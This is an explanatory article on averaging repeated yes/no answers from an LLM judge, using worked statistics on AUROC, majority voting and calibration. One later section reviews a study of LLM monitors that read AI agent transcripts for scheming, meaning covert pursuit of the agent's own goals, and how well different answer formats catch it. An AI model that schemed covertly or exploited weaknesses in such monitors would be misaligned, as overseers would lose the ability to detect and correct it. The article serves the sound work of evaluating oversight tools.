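# Averaging Repeated Answers from an LLM Judge: Accuracy Gained and Cost Paid

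## What does an LLM judge's score measure, and why ask more than once?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess a text, such as a chatbot's answer or a record of an AI agent's actions. Judges are used where human readers would be too slow or too expensive. Lail and Markham (2026) list several uses in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, including reward signals for model training, benchmarking, tests that software must pass before release, and live monitoring for policy violations.

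An LLM judge may answer differently when asked the same question twice. This variation is a defect for some purposes, but it also carries information, because a document that gets nine yes answers out of ten probably differs from one that gets two. Averaging repeated answers means asking the judge a yes/no question several times and using the share of yes answers as a graded score. The extra answers use more tokens, cost more money and sometimes take longer, so the method has to be weighed against simpler ones, such as asking once for a number.

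A publisher of technical manuals might want to find documents with a serious error, such as a load limit off by a factor of ten. The publisher gives the judge each document, asks "Does this document contain a serious error?", and accepts only a yes or no answer, called a binary verdict. Documents that actually contain a serious error are the positives, or flawed documents, and the rest are the negatives, or sound documents.

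### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the routine picks less likely tokens. If a token has raw score $z$, the routine picks it with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the judge's next token at temperature 1 is "yes" with probability 0.70 and "no" with probability 0.30. At temperature 0.5, the same raw scores give "yes" a probability of about 0.84. At temperature 0, the routine always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be "yes" every time.

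Many judges write out some reasoning before they give a verdict, a practice known as chain of thought, so repeated samples can diverge early on. In one sample, the judge might recompute the load table and find the error, while in another it discusses only the introduction and finds nothing. It may be nearly certain of its verdict each time, even though the two verdicts differ. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that in two models, the spread of probability over the possible scores was always smaller after written reasoning than without it. They attributed this to the model having committed itself to one line of reasoning.

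For any one document, the judge has a yes-rate, *p*, which is the probability that it answers yes on a single sample. The yes-rate depends on the judge, the prompt, the temperature and the document. It is not the probability that the document contains a serious error. Repeated sampling can measure *p* more precisely than one answer does. But if a judge misreads an unusual unit of measurement, it may answer yes for a sound manual every time, and fifty samples will only establish more firmly that *p* is close to 1.

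An LLM judge's consistency depends heavily on temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier test-retest studies, in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often verdicts flipped between repeated trials for two small, older OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict flipped on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them it flipped half the time.

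That last result is surprising because temperature 0 should mean always taking the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to how servers batch requests. The researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000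 texts were identical.

Such differences are a poor substitute for real sampling because they depend on how busy the server is. Estimating a yes-rate requires a temperature well above 0. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses 0.1 for single verdicts and 0.7 when it asks one judge repeatedly. However, users cannot always set the temperature. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, that model ignores any temperature the user sets. According to an error message that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gpt-5-nano accepts only the value 1. Users of such models cannot ask for the single most likely verdict.

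A judge's wavering between runs often matters little for totals over many items. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined leaderboards that rank models by a judge's verdicts and found that re-running the judge did not invert the overall ranking. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited set of test prompts. The paper also gives reason to doubt that repetition makes a judge right. Of 15 expected head-to-head orderings, 12 held in every re-run of the main judge, but only 8 held under every other judge tried.

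Averaging has a more obvious role when the judge scores a single document, because there are no errors on other documents to offset the noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 prompt-and-response pairs five times each at three temperatures. As the temperature went up, the typical spread among the five scores for one item rose from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between the average score and the items' true level held steady at about 0.88. Thirty items is a small panel, but the averages kept roughly the same order even as individual scores scattered, as one would hope.

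### From a score to a decision

To act on a ranking, the publisher must pick a threshold and send every document that scores at or above it to a human editor. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of flawed documents that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound documents that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

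Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate, as the threshold slides from strictest to loosest, gives the ROC curve (the name, "receiver operating characteristic", is a leftover from radar). The area under it, the AUROC, has a plain meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed document scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives it as a sum over all pairs of one positive *i* and one negative *j*, where *s* is the score and the *n*'s count the positives and negatives:

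$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\right]$$

Suppose two flawed documents score 8 and 6, and three sound ones score 6, 3 and 2. Of the six pairs of one flawed and one sound document, the flawed one scores higher in five and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if a judge scores every document too high by the same amount.

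AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the curve, but when positives are rare, most of the curve covers false positive rates too high to be useful. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is flawed, and the judge flags every flawed document along with 5% of the sound ones. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from a published study.) For every 1,000 documents, the editor receives one flawed document and about 50 false alarms, so only about 2% of the flagged documents are flawed. Yet this judge's AUROC is 0.975. To get down to one false alarm per flawed document, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

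Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show the same mismatch with real scores. They proved that, for a fixed share of errors in the data, AUROC is a linear function of the share of errors caught, averaged over all review budgets from 0% to 100%. A budget of 80% therefore counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their tests, a model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. They compared the judge's output probabilities with a score they had trained on the model's internal activity, and found no clear difference in AUROC. But when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, choosing them with the trained score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

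One remedy is to measure only the left-hand end of the ROC curve. The partial AUROC used here is the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 0.20, divided by 0.20, so a random judge scores 0.1 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judge with the 50 false alarms scores 0.875 on this measure, down from 0.975 on the full AUROC. The drop is fair but still mild, because a false positive rate of 0.20 is far too high when looking for one case in a thousand.

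The same judge also shows why a yes-or-no answer is hard to work with. Suppose the editor can tolerate only 10 false alarms per 1,000 documents, rather than the judge's 50. The judge doesn't rank the documents it flags, so the editor can only discard four fifths of them at random, which cuts the chance of catching a flawed document from 100% to 20%. With a graded score, the editor could raise the threshold instead, and would lose far fewer flawed documents if they tend to score near the top.

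### How a judge can give a graded score

The most direct way to get a score from an LLM judge is to ask for a numeric rating: "On a scale of 1 to 10, how likely is it that this document contains a serious error?" One call returns one number, and the threshold can be set anywhere on the scale.

Another way is to keep the yes-or-no question but read the token probabilities behind the answer, where the provider exposes them. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no" together. They call the ordinary sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this number. The same approach works for ratings. If the judge gives the token "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "9" a probability of 0.2, its most likely rating is 6, but the probability-weighted average is 6.9. Two documents that would both receive a 6 can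 then get different scores.

The vote share can be calculated without access to probabilities. The user asks the yes/no question *K* times and divides the number of yes answers by *K* to estimate the yes-rate *p*. With *K* = 5, the possible scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the user can set a threshold in five places instead of the one possible with a single verdict.

### Where repeated asking comes from

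Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized majority voting over a model's own samples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models solve problems with written reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% correct with a single most-likely solution to 74.4% with the vote. They attributed the gain to correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. This explanation applies poorly to a judge answering a yes/no question, because there is only one wrong answer and so all mistaken verdicts agree. If the judge is more likely to be wrong than right about a document, a majority vote will usually be wrong too.

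Self-consistency also discards the margin of the vote, which is needed for a graded score. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) came closer to keeping it in *G-EVAL*, where they rated summaries and dialogue on fixed scales, such as 1 to 5 for the coherence of a summary. They had noticed that judges nearly always return whole numbers, often the same one, so many texts tie. They therefore wanted to weight each rating by its token probability. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so they sampled it 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each rating as an estimate. The result is the same as averaging the 20 ratings.

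Friel and Sanyal (2023) use the yes/no version in *ChainPoll*, a method from Galileo Technologies for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims in a model's output. In ChainPoll, gpt-3.5-turbo reasons step by step about whether a text contains a hallucination, then answers yes or no. The score is the share of yes answers over repeated runs, typically five. Across four datasets, ChainPoll reached an average AUROC of 0.781, against 0.673 for the best rival method tested. It is hard to say how much of that lead came from repeating the question, because ChainPoll also used a carefully engineered prompt and some of the rival methods ran on other models.

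Practice has changed since all three methods appeared. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that self-consistency is still among the most widely used techniques of its kind, but found in all ten comparisons that turning on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers coincide more often. Stronger models also gain less from repeated sampling. In a small study by Loo (2025), *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, taking 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a mathematics benchmark from 98% to 99.6%, but used about 15 times the tokens. G-Eval took 20 ratings to estimate hidden probabilities, while Lail and Markham request eight in a single call and average them only to reduce noise. Researchers who ask one judge the same question several times, as ChainPoll does, have also begun to check how strongly the errors in its answers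 are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls such a panel a "homogeneous jury" and measures the correlation between the jurors' errors when testing their majority votes.

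## How does averaging yes/no answers produce a graded score?

Suppose each document has its own yes-rate *p*, and each answer from the judge is an independent draw at that rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, models repeated calls to a judge this way. The assumption is reasonable if every call starts afresh from the same prompt, since the judge then can't see its other answers. Under this model, the chance of getting exactly *k* yes answers out of *K* follows the binomial distribution:

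$$P(k \text{ yes}) = \binom{K}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{K-k}$$

Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single answer then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent draws add, so the number of yes answers has variance *Kp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *K* to get the vote share divides the variance by *K*², which leaves

$$\text{mean} = p, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

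For a document with a yes-rate of 0.6, the standard deviation of the share of yes answers is 0.49 with one answer, 0.22 with five and 0.11 with twenty. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many calls.

If a judge's underlying yes-rate is misleading, more calls won't correct it. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* about any judge's scores: averaging *K* of them reduces the variance in proportion to 1/*K* but leaves the bias unchanged.

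The vote share can take *K* + 1 values, from 0 out of *K* to *K* out of *K*. Documents rarely spread evenly across these values. If the judge answers yes for most documents, most will score at the top one or two values, and the publisher will still see many ties.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models a pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing a score on a hidden scale with a cutoff. One verdict shows which side of the cutoff the score fell on, but not how far away it was. Cole points out that if every score moved proportionally further from the cutoff, no verdict would change.

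Randomness between samples recovers some of that distance. Suppose the hidden score varies between samples, following a bell curve. A document whose average score is 1.28 standard deviations above the cutoff will get a yes 90% of the time, while one only 0.25 above will get a yes 60% of the time. The share of yes votes can reveal such differences only near the cutoff. Documents 3 and 4 standard deviations above it have yes-rates of 99.87% and 99.997%, which are too close to distinguish with any affordable number of votes.

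### A worked example with five answers

Suppose the publisher's judge is trigger-happy. It says yes to each flawed document 90% of the time and to each sound one 60% of the time. (These are illustrative rates, and the results calculated from them are not measurements.)

With one answer per document, the judge flags 90% of flawed documents and 60% of sound ones. To find the AUROC, take one document of each kind. The flawed one scores higher only if it gets a yes and the sound one gets a no, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. They tie if both get a yes (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) or both get a no (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), so the chance of a tie is 0.58. Counting ties as half gives

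$$\text{AUROC} = 0.36 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.58 = 0.65$$

Now let the publisher ask five times. The binomial formula gives the share of each kind of document at each count:

| Yes answers out of 5 | Flawed documents (p = 0.9) | Sound documents (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |

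A flawed document with five yeses beats every sound document with four or fewer, which is 92.2% of them. One with four yeses beats the 66.3% that have three or fewer, and so on down the table. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the chance that the flawed document scores higher:

$$0.590 \times 0.922 + 0.328 \times 0.663 + 0.073 \times 0.317 + 0.008 \times 0.087 \approx 0.786$$

The chance of a tie has fallen from 0.58 to about 0.158. The AUROC is therefore 0.786 + 0.079, or about 0.865.

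The strictest threshold, five yeses out of five, flags 59% of flawed documents and 7.8% of sound ones. With a single answer per document, the publisher could lower the false alarm rate to 7.8% only by ignoring some of the flags at random, and would then catch less than 12% of the flawed documents.

The partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 0.20, changes more. With one answer, the ROC curve runs in a straight line from the origin to a false positive rate of 0.60 and a true positive rate of 0.90. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the true positive rate is therefore 0.30. The region under this part of the curve is a triangle with area ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.20 gives a partial AUROC of 0.15. Random scoring would get 0.10.

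With five answers, the curve first climbs to a true positive rate of 0.590 at a false positive rate of 0.078. It then heads for the point where the threshold is four yeses (0.919 at 0.337), and passes 0.745 on the way at a false positive rate of 0.20. The area is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.078 \times 0.590 \;+\; 0.122 \times \frac{0.590 + 0.745}{2} \;\approx\; 0.023 + 0.082 = 0.105$$

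Dividing by 0.20 gives about 0.52. Using five answers raises the AUROC by about a third and more than triples the partial AUROC. Most of the benefit comes at the strict end of the curve, where a single yes/no answer provides no threshold.

### Why a majority vote throws the difference away

The majority verdict from five answers is barely better than a single answer at separating flawed documents from sound ones. At least three of the five answers are yes for 99.1% of flawed documents and 68.3% of sound ones. The resulting yes/no score has an AUROC of 0.654, compared with 0.650 for a single answer.

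Taking more votes makes the majority verdict worse at separating flawed documents from sound ones. With 25 answers, the majority verdict is yes for nearly all flawed documents and for 85% of sound ones, and its AUROC falls to about 0.58. The vote share from the same 25 answers has an AUROC above 0.99.

Iyengar proves that, as the number of calls grows, a majority vote becomes a test of whether the item's yes-rate is above one half. In the example, the judge's yes-rate is above one half for every item. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same effect in majority voting over a model's own answers. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the chance of recovering the right answer falls exponentially towards zero as samples are added. For the sound manuals, "yes" is the wrong answer and the more likely one.

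A majority vote is a vote share with the threshold fixed at one half, and that threshold can make the accepted answers less accurate than they would be after a single call. In one of Iyengar's examples, a judge decides whether to accept candidate answers, 40% of which are right. It always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Among the wrong answers, 60% have a yes-rate of 0.75 and the rest have a yes-rate of 0.05. After one call per answer, 56% of the accepted answers are right, compared with only 50% after a majority vote over very many calls.

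A stricter rule gives a very different result with the same yes-rates. If the judge must say yes five times out of five, it still accepts 90% of the right answers but only about 14% of the wrong ones, by the binomial formula. About 81% of the accepted answers are then right.

Majority votes sometimes help. Iyengar tested them on public verdicts from eight LLM judges, picking one of the eight at random for each call, so the votes came from different models rather than from repeated calls to one judge. On a set of competition mathematics problems, moving from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The proportion of right answers among those accepted hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A majority vote works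 when most wrong items have yes-rates below one half, but a publisher who keeps the vote share doesn't need that condition to hold.

### The ceiling that more votes approach

As *K* grows, each document's vote share approaches its yes-rate *p*, so the AUROC approaches the value the publisher would get by ranking documents on *p* itself. In the worked example, that value is 1 because every flawed document has a higher yes-rate than every sound one. The AUROC is 0.65 with one answer per document, 0.79 with three, 0.865 with five, 0.945 with ten and 0.989 with twenty.

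Real yes-rates vary from item to item; the example uses two groups of documents for simplicity. For each of the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, well over the average.

In a more realistic version of the example, the judge can't tell some sound documents from flawed ones. Suppose a fifth of the sound manuals use an unusual unit of measurement, and the judge says yes to those 90% of the time. With enough answers, a flawed document will outrank the other four fifths, but it can only tie with the unusual fifth. The ceiling on the AUROC therefore drops to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.90. With five answers, the AUROC is 0.79.

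"Ceiling" is slightly too strong a word, because the AUROC can also approach its limit from above. With a single answer, the AUROC depends only on the average yes-rate of each group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{K=1} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{flawed}} - \bar{p}_{\text{sound}}}{2}$$

Averaging more answers can lower AUROC, because the limit for large *K* depends on how the individual yes-rates are ordered, while the AUROC of a single answer depends only on each group's average yes-rate. Suppose all flawed documents have a yes-rate of 0.50, while 60% of sound ones have 0.55 and the other 40% have 0. The flawed documents have the higher average, 0.50 to 0.33, so one answer gives an AUROC of 0.585. With enough votes, the ranking approaches the order of the yes-rates themselves, and AUROC falls to 0.40 because most sound documents rank just above the flawed ones. These yes-rates are rather contrived,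 but the possibility is a reason to test a larger *K* on labelled documents before paying for it.

### Two cases where averaging adds nothing

The first is a judge that always gives the same answer to the same document. Every yes-rate is then 0 or 1, so averaging five answers gives the same score as one answer. Suppose such a judge always answers yes to a fixed 90% of the flawed documents and a fixed 60% of the sound ones, and always answers no to the rest. With one answer per document, its flag rates and its AUROC of 0.65 match those of the judge in the worked example. But its AUROC stays at 0.65 for any *K*, while the AUROC of the worked example's judge rises towards 1 as *K* grows.

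So the publisher can't tell from a judge's usual accuracy figures whether averaging will help, and has to ask the judge about some documents at least twice to find out. Two answers from the first judge would disagree on 18% of flawed documents and 48% of sound ones, while two answers from the second would never disagree.

A real judge can come close to this case. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0 and gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. It wasn't answering a yes/no question, and temperature 0 suppresses most of the variation, but the pattern would be the same. On most items the answers don't vary, so any gain from averaging has to come from the minority where they do.

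However, a document can get only yeses in a small sample even if its yes-rate is below 1. Ten yeses in a row happen 35% of the time at a yes-rate of 0.9 and about 5% of the time at 0.74. Some items that look settled may have different yes-rates that a larger sample would separate.

Iyengar models judges between these two by letting yes-rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. One parameter, the concentration, sets their spread. At one extreme, all right items share one yes-rate and all wrong items share another, as in the worked example, and at the other, every call on an item gives the same answer as the first. As the yes-rates spread towards 0 and 1, the judge's errors on the same item become more correlated, and several studies have measured this correlation.

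In the second case, the judge's answers vary between runs, but it answers yes equally often for sound and flawed documents. Averaging more answers estimates that yes-rate more precisely, but the rate doesn't help distinguish the two kinds. Whether it is 0.9 for both or 0.6 for both, their vote shares follow the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5 for any *K*.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), for example, Gemini 3 Flash compared two versions of a web page and voted for the one it expected to win more customers in a live test. The report comes from Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. For one website, all 36 votes across two separate panels went to an interactive sign-up process that eased visitors in, but the plain sign-up form had won the real test by a statistically significant margin. More votes would presumably not have corrected the error. Dooskin attributes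 such misses to folk wisdom about web design that the model absorbed in training.

### Turning a vote share into a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of documents that are flawed, so that 80% of the documents scoring 0.8 are flawed. The binomial model does not guarantee that vote shares are calibrated, so a vote share of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the document is flawed. In the worked example, the sound documents have a yes-rate of 0.6 despite having no serious errors, yet the judge still ranks documents perfectly in the long run.

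A yes-rate measures how consistently the judge gives an answer, which is different from how likely that answer is to be correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, make this distinction for models answering questions. They write that the chance that a second sample agrees with the first "is not a correctness probability", though it tends to rise with correctness. They also show that the calibration error is at most the sum of two gaps, one between the reported score and the model's true rate of agreement, and the other between that rate and how often the model is right. Extra samples shrink the first gap but not the second.

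The second gap can be large. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from several older OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, it was wrong 28% of the time. These were answers to multiple-choice questions, not judge verdicts, but the results show that different models can have different error rates at the same level of agreement.

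Dooskin ran a similar check on a judge's votes. On tests of web pages that the judge had not seen before, its panel was unanimous 33 times. On the 31 tests where those unanimous calls overlapped with an earlier run, the two runs agreed every time. But only 75.8% of the 33 calls were correct, while always picking the newer page would have scored 93.9%, so perfect repeatability wasn't a sign of accuracy here. Dooskin treats the result as inconclusive because there were so few calls. In the data used to develop the method, calls with a wide vote margin had agreed with real outcomes better than the rest.

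Even a judge with known yes-rates gives vote shares whose meaning depends on how common flawed documents are. In the worked example, each yes multiplies the odds that a document is flawed by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each no multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Five yeses therefore multiply the odds by about 7.6, and the result depends on where the odds started:

| Vote share (K = 5) | Chance flawed if half of all documents are | If 1 in 10 are | If 1 in 100 are |
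|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

A unanimous yes from this judge can mean that a document is very probably flawed or very probably fine. In the middle row, only the first column's value is above one half, although four of the five answers were yes.

The publisher can't normally look up the judge's yes-rates, but can estimate the right-hand side of such a table from labelled data. An editor reads a sample of documents and marks each one as flawed or sound. For each vote count, the publisher then uses the fraction of documents that were flawed as the probability. This method is called histogram binning, and it suits vote shares because they are already in bins. But some bins may hold very few documents. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten items per bin, and even with ten, the estimated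 fraction can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

Isotonic regression adds the requirement that a higher vote share may never get a lower probability. Suppose 20% of the documents with three yeses turn out to be flawed, but only 15% of those with four. The method pools the two groups and gives both the same value. Platt scaling assumes more about the shape. It fits a smooth curve with just two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the score *s*:

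$$P(\text{flawed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted *a* = 0.25 and *b* = −0.45 to one group of a model's confidence scores. With those values, a stated confidence of 0.999 becomes about 0.78. A vote share of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so the publisher would need to adjust the shares first, for instance by adding half a yes and half a no to every count.

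*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) applies both Platt scaling and isotonic regression to raw vote shares, though the votes come from several agents rather than one judge asked repeatedly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared calibration methods for the combined verdicts of LLM judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as they do with five votes. Platt scaling is probably the safer choice with a few hundred labels, but with thousands the simple table of fractions should work just as well.

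Calibration doesn't make the judge better at telling flawed documents from sound ones. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the documents in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, and isotonic regression can lower it slightly by creating ties. As Gulati and Wunder note, someone with a fixed number of reviews to hand out needs only the order. The probabilities matter when the publisher has to weigh the harm of a missed error against an editor's time, or compare scores from two different judges.

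The map also depends on the conditions under which the publisher fitted it. If half of the labelled documents were flawed but only 1 in 100 incoming ones are, the probabilities will be far too high, as the table shows. Changing *K* also changes the probabilities. In the worked example with half the documents flawed, a vote share of 0.8 means a 56% chance of a serious error if it comes from four yeses out of five, but a 72% chance if it comes from sixteen out of twenty.

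## How much detection performance do averaged yes/no answers recover?

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built LLM judges to read records of an AI agent's actions and look for scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues goals of its own. To decide what kind of answer to ask the judges for, they compared four formats: one yes/no verdict, the average of five yes/no verdicts, one rating from 1 to 10, and one rating from 1 to 100. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, and two synthetic datasets of 1,000 records each, half of them positives.

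They scored each format by partial AUROC, on which chance gets 0.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they give these figures:

| Answer format | Calls per record | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no verdict | 1 | 0.269 |
| Average of five yes/no verdicts | 5 | 0.495 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

They describe the 1 to 100 scale as similar to the 1 to 10 scale, and chose the shorter one for simplicity.

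Partial AUROC on this scale is the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, a range a reviewer could tolerate. Averaged over that range, a single verdict catches about 27% of the positives, five averaged verdicts catch about half, and the rating catches about 90%.

Averaging clearly helped, but it left most of the distance to the rating uncovered. The share of the gap that five answers closed (a calculation made here from the published figures) is

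$$\frac{0.495 - 0.269}{0.905 - 0.269} = \frac{0.226}{0.636} \approx 36\%$$

and it took five calls to get there, while the rating took one. Storf and colleagues put the single verdict's poor result down to its lack of gradation, which throws away whatever uncertainty the judge had.

### What a partial AUROC of 0.27 can mean

The judge behind a score of 0.269 may be quite good, even though the score looks barely better than guessing. A single verdict produces one point on the ROC plot, at its false positive rate *f* and true positive rate *t*. Straight lines join that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The left line describes a reviewer who follows a random subset of the flags, and the right line describes one who follows all of them and adds some unflagged records at random.

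If the judge flags 20% or more of the negatives, the measured region lies entirely under the left-hand line. It is a triangle with base 0.20 and height 0.20 × *t*/*f*, which gives

$$\text{partial AUROC} = 0.1 \times \frac{t}{f} \qquad (f \ge 0.20)$$

Only the ratio of the two rates matters here. A judge that catches every positive and flags 20% of the negatives scores 0.5. To match the rating's score of 0.905 with one verdict, a judge that catches every positive could flag at most 3.8% of the negatives.

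If the judge flags fewer than 20% of the negatives, the region is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

$$\text{partial AUROC} = \frac{1}{0.20}\left[\frac{f\,t}{2} + (0.20 - f)\,\frac{t + h}{2}\right], \qquad h = t + (1-t)\,\frac{0.20 - f}{1 - f}$$

where *h* is the height of the right-hand line at a false positive rate of 0.20. Very different judges come out at about 0.27 under these two formulas. The following rates are calculated, not measured:

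| Negatives flagged | Positives flagged | Partial AUROC | Full AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.5% | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 33.4% | 0.269 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 53.8% | 0.269 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 95% | 0.271 | 0.80 |

The judge in the last row finds nearly every positive but raises far too many false alarms. The judge in the first row flags few items and misses almost four in five positives. The published 0.269 fits both judges. Either the full AUROC or the two flag rates would have distinguished them.

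The trigger-happy judge needs a stricter standard and the reluctant judge a looser one, set either in the prompt or by the number of yeses required before anyone acts. Suppose each judge's answers are independent, with one yes-rate for all positives and another for all negatives. If a flag requires at least four yeses out of five, the trigger-happy judge catches 97.7% of positives and flags 5.4% of negatives, but the reluctant judge catches only about 1% of positives. If one yes out of five is enough, the reluctant judge catches 70% of positives and flags 9.6% of negatives.

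Under the same assumption, five answers would give the trigger-happy judge a partial AUROC of 0.94, higher than the 1 to 10 rating's measured score, and the reluctant judge 0.61. Gemini's measured figure with five answers was 0.495, below both. So whichever kind of judge Gemini was, its five answers about a record probably agreed with one another more often than independent draws at shared rates would have.

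A crude way to estimate how much more often the judge repeats itself is to suppose that it always gives the same answer on some records and answers the rest afresh each time. For the trigger-happy judge, this gives a score of 0.495 if it repeats itself on about half of the records. For the reluctant judge, the share is about a third. Real yes-rates surely don't divide so neatly, and other patterns would give the same score. Still, a judge whose answers vary on only some of the records would explain why five answers helped and why they didn't help more.

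### What the comparison leaves open

The three figures come from a single configuration. Storf and colleagues tested three judges on two datasets, but they give numbers in the text only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and show the other results in a bar chart. Averaging could recover more or less than 36% with another judge.

They also stopped at five answers, so we can't tell from the comparison whether ten or twenty would have narrowed the gap further. And they didn't read the token probabilities behind a yes/no verdict, which would have given a graded score from one call. They showed that a rating beats a few sampled verdicts, but the yes/no question itself may have been fine, and sampling may have been an inefficient way to read the answer.

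Storf and colleagues say that they suppressed the judge's chain of thought for this test, yet the prompts they print tell the judge to "Write your analysis in the REASONING section" before it answers. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.495 applies to a judge that wrote out its reasoning first. This matters for averaging because written reasoning affects how much repeated verdicts vary.

An older paper by Friel and Sanyal reported the opposite result, that yes/no judgments worked better than numeric scores in early experiments for ChainPoll, even with only one sample. They gave no figures for this, and their judge was a much weaker model. The choice of metric may also explain some of the disagreement. Friel and Sanyal used the full AUROC, and by that metric the judge in the table that flags too readily gets a respectable 0.80 from a single verdict. It does badly only when the measure is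 restricted to low false positive rates. Storf and colleagues' comparison is better documented, but nobody seems to have published results for both formats on the same data with both metrics.

### Sixteen answers, and sixty-four

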